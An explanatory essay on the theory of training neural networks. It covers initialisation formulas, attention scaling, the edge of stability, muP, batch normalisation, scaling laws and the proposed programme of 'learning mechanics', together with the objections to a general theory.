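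In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues therefore drew the weights with size √(2/n), which is about 0.045 for 1,000 units. Each layer then multiplies the signal by √(n/2) × √(2/n) = 1, so the signal stays the same size however many layers there are. They did a similar calculation for the slopes that backpropagation carries from the last layer to the first.

A small mistake in the size compounds, because a factor of β in each layer becomes βᴸ after L layers. Many engineers had used a fixed size of 0.01 for all their networks. With 1,000 units per layer, this shrinks the signal to 22% in each layer, and to less than a millionth after ten layers. He and colleagues applied their formula to a network with ten convolutional layers, and found that the fixed size would shrink the slopes by a factor of about 17,000 between the tenth layer and the second. The network's designers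 had indeed struggled to train their deeper models, so they first trained a model with eight convolutional layers and built the deeper ones on top of it.

Glorot and Bengio's 2010 recipe for the starting weights was √(1/n), which is right for layers without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that step, the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 in each layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network learned with either recipe, though sooner with theirs, and that a 30-layer network learned only with theirs. Stein and Raidl cited this experiment as evidence that training is sensitive to how people draw the starting weights. That is true, but the formula also shows which recipes will cause trouble and why the trouble gets worse with depth.

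The formula doesn't predict accuracy or the exact depth at which training fails. On a 14-layer network, the two recipes gave error rates of 33.90% and 33.82%. The 30-layer network, once it could learn, was less accurate than the 14-layer one. The derivation also assumes that weights and inputs are independent, which is true only before training.

### Attention scores

A similar calculation explains a small detail of the transformer. In attention, each position in the text produces a list of numbers called a query, and every position it can draw on produces a list called a key. The network multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the results to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

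share of a position = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided every score by √d before applying softmax, where d is the length of the query and the key. If the entries of both are independent, with average 0 and typical size 1, then a sum of d products has typical size √d. Their transformer used d = 64, so a typical score would be about 8. If two positions have scores of 8 and 0, softmax gives them shares of 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the second contributes almost nothing. Dividing by √64 = 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, and the shares into 0.73 and 0.27.

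This matters because the network has to learn where to attend. When one of two positions has share p, a small change in its score changes the share by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.0003 for the unscaled scores and 0.197 for the scaled ones. After allowing for the division by 8, a small change in the original score has about 73 times as much effect with scaling. Without scaling, the network begins by attending to nearly random positions, and gradient descent can hardly correct this.

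Vaswani and colleagues wrote only that they "suspect" this is the reason. Their evidence was that unscaled attention had done worse than another method when d was large, but about as well when d was small. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention* (2023) later found severe distortion without scaling even at d = 16. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as standard theory that the division keeps scores comparable when designers change d.

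But this result, too, is about random numbers. Once training has made a query match a key, most of the products have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to d instead of √d. If the average product is 0.5, the scaled score is 32/8 = 4 at d = 64 and 128/16 = 8 at d = 256. Keeping scores comparable across values of d in a trained network would require dividing by d.

### The limit on the learning rate

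The simplest theory of the learning rate η uses a loss with a single weight w:

loss = ½aw²

The number a is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. The slope is aw, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a = 19, that factor is −0.9, so the weight changes sign at each step but gets closer to zero. With a = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times its starting value. In general, gradient descent diverges when the curvature is greater than 2/η.

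A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and researchers call the largest one its sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that a network's sharpness during training depends on the learning rate η. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. As Simon and colleagues describe, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. A learning rate of 0.01 would thus lead to a sharpness of about 200, and a learning rate of 0.02 to about 100. On the simple quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged, and preventing this would require a learning rate low enough to keep 2/η above the sharpness. In these networks, the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

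We can see how a network might survive overshooting with the two-weight network, w₂ · w₁ · x, and its target of 2. At the lowest points of its loss, where w₁w₂ = 2, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². From starting weights of 2 and 0.5, very small steps lead to 2.15 and 0.93, where the sharpness is 5.48. If the learning rate is 0.4, however, the limit is 2/0.4 = 5, so gradient descent cannot settle at that point. The output instead swings from 1 to 2.86, then 0.95, then 2.53. Each step also multiplies w₁² − w₂², the quantity that very small steps conserve, by

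1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 2)²

Each swing therefore brings the two weights closer to equal, and solutions with more equal weights are less sharp. Overshooting thus moves gradient descent to a flatter solution, where the swings die down and the weights settle at about 1.80 and 1.11, with a sharpness of 4.47.

Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this effect in 2022. Cohen and colleagues turned it into a way of predicting training in 2025, with what they call central flows. They follow the smooth path down the middle of the swings and not every jump. When the weights swing in one direction, the average slope along this path is

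slope of the loss + ½σ² × slope of the sharpness

where σ² is the average square of the swings. The second term acts like a penalty on sharpness. Nobody has to fit σ² to the data, because only one value of it will hold the sharpness at 2/η. The theory therefore predicts both the path of the weights and the size of the swings. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions closely match experiments on realistic networks, for several optimisers (rules for updating the weights). So the learning rate limits how sharp a region the network can enter, besides setting how fast it moves.

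Central flows don't explain why the sharpness rises. Researchers can prove that it does in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Central flows also cover only training that uses all the data at every step. In practice, engineers use a small random batch at each step, which adds noise, and the theories of noisy training so far cover more specialised cases.

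### Tuning a small model for a large one

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trying several. This is very expensive for a large language model, because each trial may be a long training run. Engineers would like to tune a small model and use the same learning rate for the large one, but the best learning rate normally falls as networks get wider.

The reason is that weight changes made by training add up faster than random ones. Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the size of its slope. For a given input, these changes tend to push a unit's sum in the same direction. If the inputs have size 1, n changes therefore add up to about n × η, whereas random changes would add up to about √n × η. With η = 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.1 in a layer with 100 inputs, but by about 10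 in a layer with 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the change about the same at every width.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for whole networks in 2021 and called the result the maximal update parameterization, or μP. For a transformer trained with Adam, the main ones are:

- In hidden layers, the starting weights shrink with the square root of the width, and the learning rate shrinks with the width itself.
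- In the first layer, the learning rate stays the same, because the number of inputs doesn't grow.
- In the last layer, the starting weights and the learning rate both shrink with the width.
- Attention scores are divided by d and not √d, because trained queries and keys match.

"Maximal update" means that every layer changes as much as it can while its outputs stay bounded. As a result, even an infinitely wide network learns new features, unlike in lazy training.

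In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested whether this lets the learning rate carry over. They trained transformers of many widths on Wikipedia text. Under the usual rules, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, while under μP it stayed nearly constant. They then tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings to train BERT-large, a Google language model with 350 million. Their version did better than the published one, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. In their largest test, they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It also beat the published results for that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training.

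Not every setting carries over to larger models. Yang and colleagues excluded those that control regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights, because their best values also depend on the amount of data. In 2024, Lucas Lingle tested μP on transformers with up to 10 billion weights. The best learning rate carried over in most of the important cases, but some common changes to the architecture prevented this.

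The theory is exact only at infinite width, so an engineer can't use it to work out how wide the small model has to be. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that a few statistics of the network largely determine the best settings, and that these statistics stop changing once the network reaches a modest width. That would help explain why μP works so well in practice.

### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

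Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced at Google in 2015, had a less successful explanation. The method takes each unit's outputs over the current batch of training examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another. An image classifier with batch normalisation reached the same accuracy as one without it in a fourteenth of the training steps.

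Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change. Later layers have to keep adapting to this shift, and batch normalisation should help by keeping the average and spread of their inputs steady. As evidence, they showed that the inputs to a typical unit in a small digit-reading network were steadier with the method than without it.

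Rahimi used this as an example of alchemy in his speech. He asked for evidence that batch normalisation reduces the shift and for an explanation of why that would speed up training. He and Recht later stressed that they admired the method, which "works amazingly well in practice".

In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT put the shift back in by training an image classifier with batch normalisation and adding random noise after each normalisation step. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, which made the inputs to the later layers less steady than in a network with no normalisation. If steadiness explained the benefit of batch normalisation, the benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without.

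Ioffe and Szegedy may have cared about something other than a steady average and spread, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift more directly. They compared the slopes for a layer's weights before and after updating all the earlier layers. A big difference means that the layer's update was based on outdated information. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much of this shift as those without, and sometimes more.

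"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) proposed that batch normalisation helps because it makes the loss smoother. The loss and its slope change less abruptly along the direction of a step, so gradient descent can safely take larger steps. The paper reports measurements of this effect during training and proves versions of it for adding a single normalisation layer. Other ways of rescaling the units, which do not keep the spread steady in the same way, worked about as well and also made the loss smoother.

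This explanation is better supported than the original but probably incomplete. At the edge of stability, the learning rate sets the sharpness, so the smoothness of the loss doesn't depend on the architecture alone. A full explanation would have to show how batch normalisation changes the path of training, as well as how smooth the loss is at a given point.

### Explanations and stories told afterwards

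Internal covariate shift sounded plausible as an explanation for three years, but it lacked a test of what would happen if the shift changed and everything else stayed the same. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, ties good explanations to this kind of counterfactual reasoning, and complains that deep learning researchers propose many explanations after the fact and do not check them in advance. The formula for starting weights does much better because it predicts the result of choosing 0.01 or √(1/n) instead, and He and colleagues could check it on a deeper network than people normally trained.

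Philosophers have also asked whether mathematics can help explain facts about nature. In 2005, Alan Baker discussed cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, so the cicadas rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. A 12-year cicada would meet a 4-year predator every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only once in 52 years. Baker argued that the theorem about prime numbers is part of the explanation for the cicadas' cycles, not just a convenient way to describe them.

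Marc Lange (2013) gave a simpler example. A mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. Lange thought such explanations work by showing that a result is more necessary than any law of nature could make it. But necessity alone isn't enough, as Carl Craver and Mark Povich argued in 2017. If the mother did share her strawberries equally, it follows with the same necessity that she didn't have 23, but her sharing them doesn't explain why.

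A random sum grows with √n on any computer and for any data that meets the assumptions, so this result comes close to Lange's kind of explanation. The claim that a network will then fail to train also depends on how gradient descent responds to huge or tiny slopes, which people have to test. Craver and Povich's point also applies here, so a derivation should start from something the designer can change, such as the size of the weights, and lead to the result.

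Gated layers are a good test of these standards because two explanations for Shazeer's result appeared in 2026. In *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, Queiruga (2026) argues that gated layers can represent smooth curves with fewer weights. An ordinary layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can only build a curve from straight pieces. With ten equal pieces between 0 and 1, its largest error for x² is 0.0025, and with twenty it is about 0.0006. A single gated unit can compute x² exactly by multiplying x by x. For smooth curves in general, Queiruga derived that doubling the number of weights divides the error by four in an ordinary layer and by eight in a gated one.

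In other words, the error should fall as the number of weights to the power −2 or −3. On a test curve, Queiruga measured −2.18 and −3.12. The theory also suggested a new layer that multiplies three sums together and might reach −4. It reached about −3.5, better than the gated layer but short of the prediction. On real data, gated layers improved faster with size at predicting noise from aircraft wings (−0.39 against −0.25) but not at predicting Californian house prices (−0.09 for both). Queiruga notes that the derivation is for one input and a shallow network, and that the effect may not be the main one in large models. The experiments on the test curve also used a more powerful optimiser than gradient descent, so they show what the layers can represent, not what ordinary training would find.

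Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, think gated layers mainly make training faster. They use the neural tangent kernel K, which measures how far a correction to one example carries over to another. For a very wide network with one gated layer, they derived

K for the gated network ≈ K × (x · x′)/d

where x · x′ multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds up the results, and d is how many numbers each input has. The extra factor is about 1 for an example with itself, but close to 0 for two unrelated examples. Correcting one example therefore interferes less with the others.

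Suppose there are two examples, and K is 1 for each with itself and 0.5 between them. The two error patterns then have λ values of 1.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 3. If the gate multiplies the 0.5 between the examples by 0.2, the λ values become 1.1 and 0.9, a ratio of 1.22. This ratio is the condition number κ, and the loss after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times the initial loss. After five steps, the loss is at most 13% of its initial value for the ordinary network and 0.02% for the gated one.

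Lyu and colleagues assume random inputs and a network whose hidden features barely change, and these assumptions don't hold for language models. But they also compared gated and ordinary versions of GPT-2 and of an image transformer. At the same training loss, both versions had similar generalisation gaps, as one would expect if the gates mostly speed up training.

Both explanations may be partly right. If gated layers helped only by speeding up training, their advantage should shrink as training goes on. In Shazeer's runs, the best gated layer's loss was 0.055 lower than the ordinary layer's after about 65,000 steps and 0.044 lower after eight times as many. The advantage shrank only slightly, so speed seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the models might still have been improving. Shazeer also tested a layer that multiplies two sums without any nonlinear function. Its loss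 was 1.648, well below the ordinary layer's 1.677, which suggests that the multiplication itself matters, a result consistent with both explanations.

### Finding the same recipes by trial

An engineer might object that this mathematics is unnecessary because trial and error finds the same recipes. Shazeer's layers worked for six years before anyone derived their advantages. *All you need is a good init* (Mishkin and Matas, 2015) chose the starting weights by running data through the network and rescaling each layer in turn until its output had a variance of 1, so it didn't need a new formula for each type of layer. The method worked for several nonlinear functions and produced networks at least as accurate as those from standard methods.

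But their method relies on the theoretical idea that the signal should keep the same size from layer to layer. Without that idea, an engineer whose 30-layer network doesn't learn could change the learning rate, the data, the architecture or the weights, but would have little reason to try any one of them first.

Design choices found by trial and error also tend to depend on one another. Rahimi and Recht observed that practitioners adjust their architectures until the usual optimisers can train them, so an optimiser that reduces training error faster can do worse on test data. A derivation that states its assumptions helps engineers see what they can safely change. For example, the argument for dividing attention scores by √d assumes that the queries and keys are unrelated, so it does not justify keeping the rule when they match.

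Mathematics can also suggest an option that nobody has found by trial. In *The Science of Deep Learning* (2015), Yarin Gal discusses dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. At least five earlier attempts to use it in recurrent networks had limited success. Gal's Bayesian theory of dropout implied that the network should switch off the same units at every step of a sequence, and preliminary tests seemed to support this. Gal also pointed out that we learn less from failures found by trial when they don't test a theory. Researchers had found that batch normalisation fails in certain networks, for example, but they had no hypothesis to revise.

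μP is so useful because trial and error is least practical for the largest models, where engineers can afford only a few full runs. But Nguyen notes that people still choose most hyperparameters by search and intuition, and search can also improve on theory. In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, using four sets of rules for scaling with width. All four let the learning rate carry over from small models to large ones if each layer had a suitable learning-rate rule of its own. With new rules for each layer, the usual parameterization did better than μP. They found that the assumptions behind earlier derivations would often have ruled out the best choice. Theory still guided their search, because it had already reduced the problem to finding, for each layer, the power of the width by which the learning rate should shrink.

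## The search for a general theory of training, from 2020

Engineers use rules like μP to work out how to change one setting when a network gets wider. A general theory of training would have to predict how a whole run turns out and explain why. Since 2020 researchers have been able to predict one outcome very well, the loss of a language model, but they found the formula by measuring hundreds of models rather than deriving it.

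### Predicting the loss of a language model

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a network's loss from its size, its data and the computation spent on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode tokens and positions. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed

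loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights. This is a power law, which means that every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. The gains are regular but expensive. By this formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

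Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built bigger and bigger models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They proposed the formula

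L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the cost of having a finite network, and the third is the cost of training it on a finite amount of text.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Models measured partway through, before the rate had come down, had a higher loss than models whose schedule ended at that point. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be and contributed to the advice to favour larger models. Their formulas described their own runs well, but they had no theory from which they could have predicted that the schedule mattered.

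The formula also depends on careful fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied that the best model should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's two other methods.

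We can use the corrected formula to check DeepMind's best-known prediction. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion weights and saw 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and DeepMind put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³. The lowest loss for that budget comes from a model with about 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind had reached nearly the same answer in advance by its other methods and trained a model called Chinchilla to test it:

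| Model | Weights | Tokens | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This was a success for the formula, because Chinchilla is over four times larger than any model used to fit it. But the formula gives only the difference in loss, 0.026, and nobody could have worked out the exam results from that. DeepMind also noticed that the best model size departed slightly from a power law at larger budgets, so an extrapolation from very small models would have been wrong.

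### Where the exponents come from

No accepted theory explains why the exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, and without one it's hard to know when the law will fail or how to get a better law. Simon and colleagues call predicting these exponents from the data and architecture a decisive test for any theory of scaling. They write that, as of 2026, no framework can do this robustly across realistic settings. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) adds that rigorous proofs have progressed from linear regression to shallow networks that learn features, but that none covers transformers or attention.

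Exact results exist for much simpler language models. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model that predicts the next token from the current token alone and represents each token by a fixed random vector. Word frequencies in natural text roughly follow a power law, called Zipf's law. Enoch and Dohmatob used this to derive how the loss depends on the length of the vectors, and experiments on real text closely matched the derived curves. Because the model has no attention and ignores earlier tokens, the result shows that limited size alone can produce a power law, but it doesn't establish that this happens in a transformer.

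Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent for real transformers. Their argument has three steps:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker link. So a model trained on P tokens can only learn to use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
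- The next token gets easier to predict as one sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).
- If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach, then only that reach limits it. Putting the first two steps together, its loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Ten times as much data should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the loss above the floor to 65% of its previous value. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185, for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Results from transformers trained from scratch on different amounts of this text matched both predictions within the margin of error.

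The agreement is impressive because the formula has no constant that the researchers could adjust to match the learning curves. But the prediction depends partly on trained models as well as on the text. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so the researchers had to estimate γ from the models' losses. Different kinds of model gave similar values. The experiments also covered only cases where the amount of data limited performance and usable contexts were a few tens of tokens long, while current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more.

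A rival explanation makes the exponents almost independent of the text. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose

L = c₁/(training time)^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth + L₀

They attribute the first term to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. As a model learns to make confident predictions, softmax slows its progress in a way that depends little on the data. The width term arises because networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work, and their errors average out.

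The number of weights in a transformer is about 12 × width² × depth. Doubling both width and depth therefore takes eight times as many weights and halves both terms, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for size. Training time grows with the number of tokens when a model sees each token once, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. Both exponents are close to the corrected Chinchilla values. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four public models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. Their formula also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly mattered, because the loss barely changes near the best ratio of width to depth, which Liu and Gore put at about 64 for DeepMind's models.

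On this view, a different dataset changes the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues expect the exponents to change. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right: the text sets the exponent early in training, and softmax sets it once the model's predictions become confident. They say their hypothesis needs more verification. Existing evidence doesn't decide the matter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally for both web text and computer code, but that would also be true if both exponents changed by the same factor. *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, which is evidence somewhat against Liu and Gore's view. A good test would be to train large models well past the early stage on two kinds of text with clearly different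 values of γ/(2β) and see whether the exponents differ.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors published their proposal in April 2026 and revised it in November. Kunin told Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, that most of them had just finished their doctorates and that the paper grew out of a week they spent together in a cabin. He described learning as a model's movement through the space of its possible weights. The name learning mechanics refers to the branches of physics that explain how things move.

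The proposal cites five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Training often becomes simpler when the network is infinitely large, as a gas does when it has infinitely many particles. Coarse measurements such as the loss follow simple laws. Theorists can work out the effects of hyperparameters separately from the rest of training. And networks with different architectures and training data often behave alike, which suggests a common cause.

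Simon and colleagues compare the laws found by measurement to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them. One law of training has already been both measured and explained. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues found that late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same activity for all images of one class, and that the averages for the different classes end up equally far apart. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual loss together with a small penalty on large weights. Scaling laws still lack such an explanation.

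They set seven requirements for a finished theory:

- fundamental: it starts from the actual rules of training, and any shortcut assumptions must eventually follow from those rules
- mathematical: it makes exact statements about quantities
- predictive: simple, repeatable experiments can check it
- comprehensive: it covers the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together
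- intuitive: it makes deep learning less mysterious
- useful: it reduces tuning, helps people design datasets and supports work on safety
- humble: it states where it stops working

Nothing so far meets all seven criteria. The Chinchilla formula is mathematical, predictive and useful, but it isn't fundamental and it covers only the loss. The neural tangent kernel is derived from the rules of training and has clear limits, but it leaves out feature learning, so it isn't comprehensive.

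Much of the programme rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one. Meteorologists make a similar approximation when they divide the atmosphere into a grid because they can't solve its equations at every point. A finer grid gives a more accurate forecast. Likewise, making a network wider or deeper, or training it in smaller steps, should reduce the approximation error but require more computation. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, but they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that people could not get in any other way.

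The learning rate shows how hard that may be to find. Large steps can steer a network towards flatter solutions, which sometimes generalise better, so coarseness seems to help. But central flows reproduce this effect with a smooth path plus a penalty on sharpness, so the benefit doesn't require large steps. A defender of the hypothesis could answer many similar examples by adding a suitable term to the infinite theory. The hypothesis will be easier to test once someone specifies which terms are allowed.

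A theory of infinite networks also has to specify how the networks become infinite. An infinitely wide network can be lazy or rich, depending on how its weights shrink as it widens. Depth involves a similar choice. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing it by the square root of the depth makes the signal wander randomly. Transformers trained in these two ways reach different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. Size and data may also have to grow together, because an infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset exactly and so has no scaling law for size.

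### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to explain only part of a model, and they divide the work between three fields. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, would be its biology. Its psychology would be the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals through the model's behaviour. They compare these fields roughly to Marr's three levels, with physics at the bottom.

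A mathematical theory of training has no terms for describing what a feature means. Interpretability does, but it relies heavily on human judgement, and Simon and colleagues think it needs firmer foundations. Many interpretability researchers assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific structures to explain, such as the wave-like patterns that small networks learn when trained on arithmetic.

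Evolution may be a better comparison than physics. Simon and colleagues also hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, which seems closer to what they propose. Evolution explains how organs came to exist, and a theory of training would explain how a network came to contain certain circuits. But a physiologist still has to examine a liver to find out how it works. Biologists learned a great deal about livers before anyone had a theory of evolution, so interpretability researchers don't need to wait for a theory of training.

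### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also want a science of training, but they start from the behaviour that developers care about. They complain that developers usually train a model and patch it afterwards. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", for example, the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

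Biderman and colleagues judge scientific theories of AI by criteria borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A good theory makes accurate predictions, is consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, applies beyond the cases that inspired it, needs few independent assumptions, and leads to new discoveries. They think most AI research can't yet be judged this way because it doesn't produce theories. The two accounts of scaling exponents are exceptions. Liu and Gore's account has the wider scope, while Cagnetta and colleagues' account has passed a stricter test of accuracy on a narrower range of models.

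Biderman and colleagues also describe three abilities that would show progress, each harder than the one before. The easiest is to predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it starts. Laboratories already predict the loss, and use the prediction to notice when a run is going wrong. Other properties are harder to predict. One group, which included Biderman, hypothesised in advance that a language model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise is still an open problem.

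A forecast of the average loss can also miss abrupt changes in a model's skills. Biderman and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sara Kangaslahti and others, who split a smooth loss curve by type of example and found that the model had learned individual skills in sudden jumps.

The next step is to intervene, which means changing a training run while it is still going. Angelica Chen and colleagues noticed that a language model suddenly develops an internal representation of syntax, and that its grammar improves soon afterwards. They changed when the representation appeared, which confirmed that it causes the improvement. The order of the two events alone would be weaker evidence, because a third change could have caused both.

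The hardest is designing, where developers choose a property in advance and build a training procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official US statistics do. Matching those rates in the training pictures isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that gives the desired result.

They stress that these abilities are only signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why either works. For example, laboratories use scaling laws to plan training runs, but researchers still dispute the reason for their exponents.

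### Objections to a general theory

Many researchers doubt that there will be a general theory. Some point out that capable people have tried for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only worked well for a short time, that the field now has more people and far better experiments, and that other sciences also took decades. These points explain why there is no theory yet, but they aren't evidence that one is coming. Their optimism can at least be tested, because they list ten open problems, including the prediction of scaling exponents, that they expect a theory to solve within about ten years.

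Practitioners complain instead that theory doesn't help them. Simon and colleagues write that it plays little role in everyday work. In the Imbue interview, Simon gave μP as the main counterexample and said it was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Sceptics reply that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with a short informal argument, though theory has also guided the experiments.

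More worryingly, theorists have mostly explained effects that experimenters had already found, such as the edge of stability and scaling laws. A later explanation can still be convincing if nothing in it can be adjusted to fit the results, as in the work of Cagnetta and colleagues, but predicting something nobody has seen is better. Learning mechanics has made no prediction as striking as Charles Darwin's, which Biderman and colleagues give as an example. In 1862, Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay almost 30 centimetres deep, and predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Other naturalists found the moth over forty years later.

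Even with a complete learning mechanics, we might not understand any particular network. We could know why training on text produces models that can add without knowing that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel paths. Simon and colleagues accept this and leave such questions to interpretability, so their programme, which aims at a theory of training, is narrower than their title. Biderman and colleagues see an advantage in focusing on training, because an account of training applies to every model the process produces, while an account of one network may not apply to the next. But someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release needs to know about that model, and general facts about its training may not be enough.

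Others think the important theory would be about data. No method can learn well from every possible dataset, so networks must be exploiting something that real images and texts have in common. Simon and colleagues agree and include the study of data in learning mechanics. The work on scaling exponents suggests they are right to study data and networks together. Cagnetta and colleagues needed two statistics of language, but they also had to assume that the network quickly makes good use of the context within its reach. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, which would then learn more slowly from the same text.

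The newest objection is that there is little point in people trying to understand AI, because AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems.

The second reply looks weaker after the autumn of 2026. In November an AI research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. If AI can solve problems like these, it may well be able to derive a scaling exponent, a definite number that researchers can check with a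 training run.

But both of those problems had exact statements, so a computer could check whether a proof was correct. Several of the ten open problems in learning mechanics lack one. One is how to define a feature, and another is which notion of simplicity, if any, networks are biased toward. Part of the work is to find a useful definition, and a proof checker can't confirm that a definition is useful.

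The objection is also more about whether people can understand a theory than whether one will exist, since a theory that AI discovers is still a theory. Biderman and colleagues warn that automated research could produce better models without better explanations of them. The recent proofs are mildly encouraging. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

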